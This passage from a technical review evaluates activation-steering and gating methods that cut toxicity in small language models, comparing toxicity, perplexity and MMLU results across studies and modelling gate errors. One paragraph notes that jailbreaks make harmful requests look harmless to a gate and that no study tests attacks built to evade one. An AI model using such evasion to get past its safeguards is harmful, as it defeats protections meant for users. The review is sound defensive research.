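| No gate, stronger | 12.1% | 15.17 | 57.2% |
| DSAS, weaker | 11.8% | 14.10 | 60.0% |
| DSAS, stronger | 7.2% | 14.58 | 59.1% |

At about 12% toxicity, the model loses 3.6 points on MMLU without the gate and less than one point with it. The gate gives a better trade-off between toxicity and ability because it stays mostly closed on ordinary text, so the researchers can steer toxic text harder. The stronger setting used an overall strength of 1 without the gate and 2 with it.

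The improvement depends on the classifier. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the classifier's training data, g settled around 0.5 for every text. DSAS then worked like ordinary steering at half strength, and its curve moved back to that of ungated steering.

### Missed detections and false alarms

On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the DSAS classifier was right 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. To see how errors of that size could affect an on-off gate, suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the unsteered model would answer all 100. Suppose also that steering, when it is on, prevents 90% of harmful answers but spoils 5% of ordinary ones.

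| | Harmful answers left | Ordinary answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100 | 0 |
| Steering on every request | 10 | 495 |
| Gate that catches 78% of harm, with 22% false alarms | 30 | 109 |
| Looser gate that catches 90%, with 40% false alarms | 19 | 198 |

The first gate prevents more than three-quarters of the damage to ordinary answers, but leaves three times as many harmful answers as steering every request does. Stronger steering doesn't affect the 22 harmful requests that the gate misses. Because harmful requests are rare, about 97% of the requests that trigger the gate are harmless.

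A gate like DSAS makes both kinds of error less severe, since a harmful text with g = 0.4 still gets some steering. CAST steers either fully or not at all, and research groups have seen it fail in opposite ways. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 2B, it seldom triggered, so MMLU was unchanged but toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%. When Sheng's group tested CAST, it scored zero on mathematics, which they attribute to false alarms.

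Attackers make detection harder by disguising harmful requests as harmless ones. In Goyal and Daumé's plots, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless ones, where a gate is most likely to make mistakes. Few tests of these gates include such attacks. Some TET prompts use tricks, such as telling the model to begin with an apology and then comply, but the DSAS and GAPS studies include no attacks designed to get past the gate.

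### The figures side by side

For each method, the table shows the models with the largest and smallest relative falls in toxicity on one set of prompts. The last column lists which of five things the method's developers did not test: free-text quality, code, creative writing, over-refusal and jailbreaks.

| Method and model | Prompts | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
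| LinEAS, Gemma 2 2B | TET | 13.4% → 4.0% | 14.79 → 15.46 | 53.0% → 52.2% | All five |
| LinEAS, DeepSeek 7B | TET | 18.6% → 12.1% | 8.49 → 8.38 | 48.3% → 48.1% | All five |
| DSAS, Gemma 2 2B | TET | 18.5% → 3.5% | 14.81 → 14.78 | 53.1% → 51.8% | All but code |
| DSAS, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TET | 25.5% → 8.6% | 13.65 → 14.16 | 60.8% → 59.8% | All but code |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma 2 2B | TET | 18.5% → 6.9% | 14.81 → 15.33 | 53.1% → 52.9% | Code, creative writing |
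| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5 7B | TET | 29.4% → 16.3% | 10.66 → 11.08 | 74.2% → 72.7% | Code, creative writing |
| GAPS, Gemma 3 4B | RealToxicityPrompts | 6.5% → 0.5% | 16.06 → 16.54 | 0.586 → 0.569 | All five |
| GAPS, Qwen 3 1.7B | RealToxicityPrompts | 6.4% → 2.3% | 13.43 → 14.07 | 0.539 → 0.538 | All five |
| CausalDetox, Llama 3 8B | ParaDetox | 0.475 → 0.364 | 13.00 → 13.44 | Mathematics instead: 51.4% → 46.7% | All but free-text quality |
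| CausalDetox, Vicuna 7B | ParaDetox | 0.387 → 0.348 | 12.88 → 13.89 | Mathematics instead: 46.0% → 40.5% | All but free-text quality |

The DSAS rows show DSAS combined with contrastive activation addition, and the GAPS rows show GAPS combined with DSAS. The AlphaSteer figures come from the DSAS study. For GAPS, the MMLU column gives the average probability of the right answer. For CausalDetox, toxicity is an average classifier score, and perplexity is calculated on the model's own output. CausalDetox's fluency ratings from an LLM judge rose in some cases and fell in others.

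The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because toxicity before steering varies between studies. Unsteered Gemma 2 2B gave 13.4% toxic answers in the LinEAS study and 18.5% in the DSAS study, although both used TET and the same classifier. The choice of prompts affects the starting rate even more. On 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts, the models in the LinEAS study started at only 3% to 4%, and steering cut that by roughly half to four-fifths.

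The way researchers chose the steering strength also affects these figures. For DSAS, GAPS and AlphaSteer, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU accuracy within 3% of their starting values. In the DSAS study, that 3% was 1.6 to 2.2 points of accuracy. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the researchers chose the strengths using the final test scores, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. They also didn't account for confidence intervals when applying the limits.

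Each group found that its own method did best, so tests by rival groups are especially useful. In the DSAS study, adding DSAS to contrastive activation addition cut toxicity by 66% to 81%. When Fereidouni and colleagues tested a similar combination on newer models, it cut toxicity by 37% to 46%, and on Qwen 3 it did worse than CAST. Differences in models, prompts and layers may explain the gap. AlphaSteer was at a disadvantage in the DSAS study because it had to learn a matrix of millions of values from only a few dozen sentences.

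### Would the results carry over to a deployed assistant?

A gate trained to recognise insults can easily tell Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions from toxic text. A conditional method can therefore leave perplexity and MMLU scores intact and still interfere with harmless text that resembles toxic text, such as a villain's dialogue, a complaint that quotes abuse or a moderator's report. The DSAS and GAPS studies don't test such text. The limits of perplexity and MMLU described earlier therefore matter even more for conditional steering than for ordinary steering.

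Another limitation is that nearly all the models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Leading assistants are far more capable and have had much more safety training, so they probably insult users less often, which leaves less toxicity to remove. In the toxicity studies, the steering vectors and gates come from rude or hateful sentences, so these results are little evidence of how well steering handles polite requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. AlphaSteer's tests are more useful to a developer, but they don't cover long tasks or creative work.

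There is also little evidence that steering was needed. Of the four toxicity studies, only the LinEAS study compares steering with prompting, and its prompt is a one-line instruction to continue "in a non-toxic way". That instruction lowered toxicity on TET by 8% to 16% but raised it on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models. A well-tuned instruction might do much better on a model trained to follow instructions, as the safety instruction did in O'Brien's tests on Phi-3 Mini.

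Fine-tuning was a stronger alternative to LinEAS. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to score well on the same classifier that graded the final answers. On TET, this cut toxicity more than LinEAS did on all four models, and it lowered MMLU scores less on three of them. Training on the grading classifier gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage, and it took about ten times as long to train as LinEAS. Still, the result weakens any claim that steering is the least damaging way to reduce toxicity.

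The broader benchmarks are less encouraging. SteerScope found no activation-steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than prompting did without causing larger side effects. Sprejer and colleagues found large losses of accuracy when they steered towards styles such as humour. These results are compatible with the toxicity studies, because adding a concept to every answer probably takes a bigger change than removing insults from a few. The DSAS and GAPS studies also chose the steering strength that cut toxicity most while keeping the loss of ability within a set limit, whereas Sprejer's group used one default strength.

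But some of the favourable results might look worse under the broader benchmarks, which measure more kinds of damage. Raj's settings protected MMLU scores but not mathematics scores, and CausalDetox reduced accuracy in mathematics while hardly changing Llama 3's perplexity. The LinEAS and GAPS studies include no mathematics benchmark, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that steering can make small open models much less toxic while lowering their MMLU scores by one or two points. That is a good reason to test conditional steering for a deployed assistant, starting with AlphaSteer's broader set of tests. It doesn't establish that the assistant would be safer or that its users would notice no loss.
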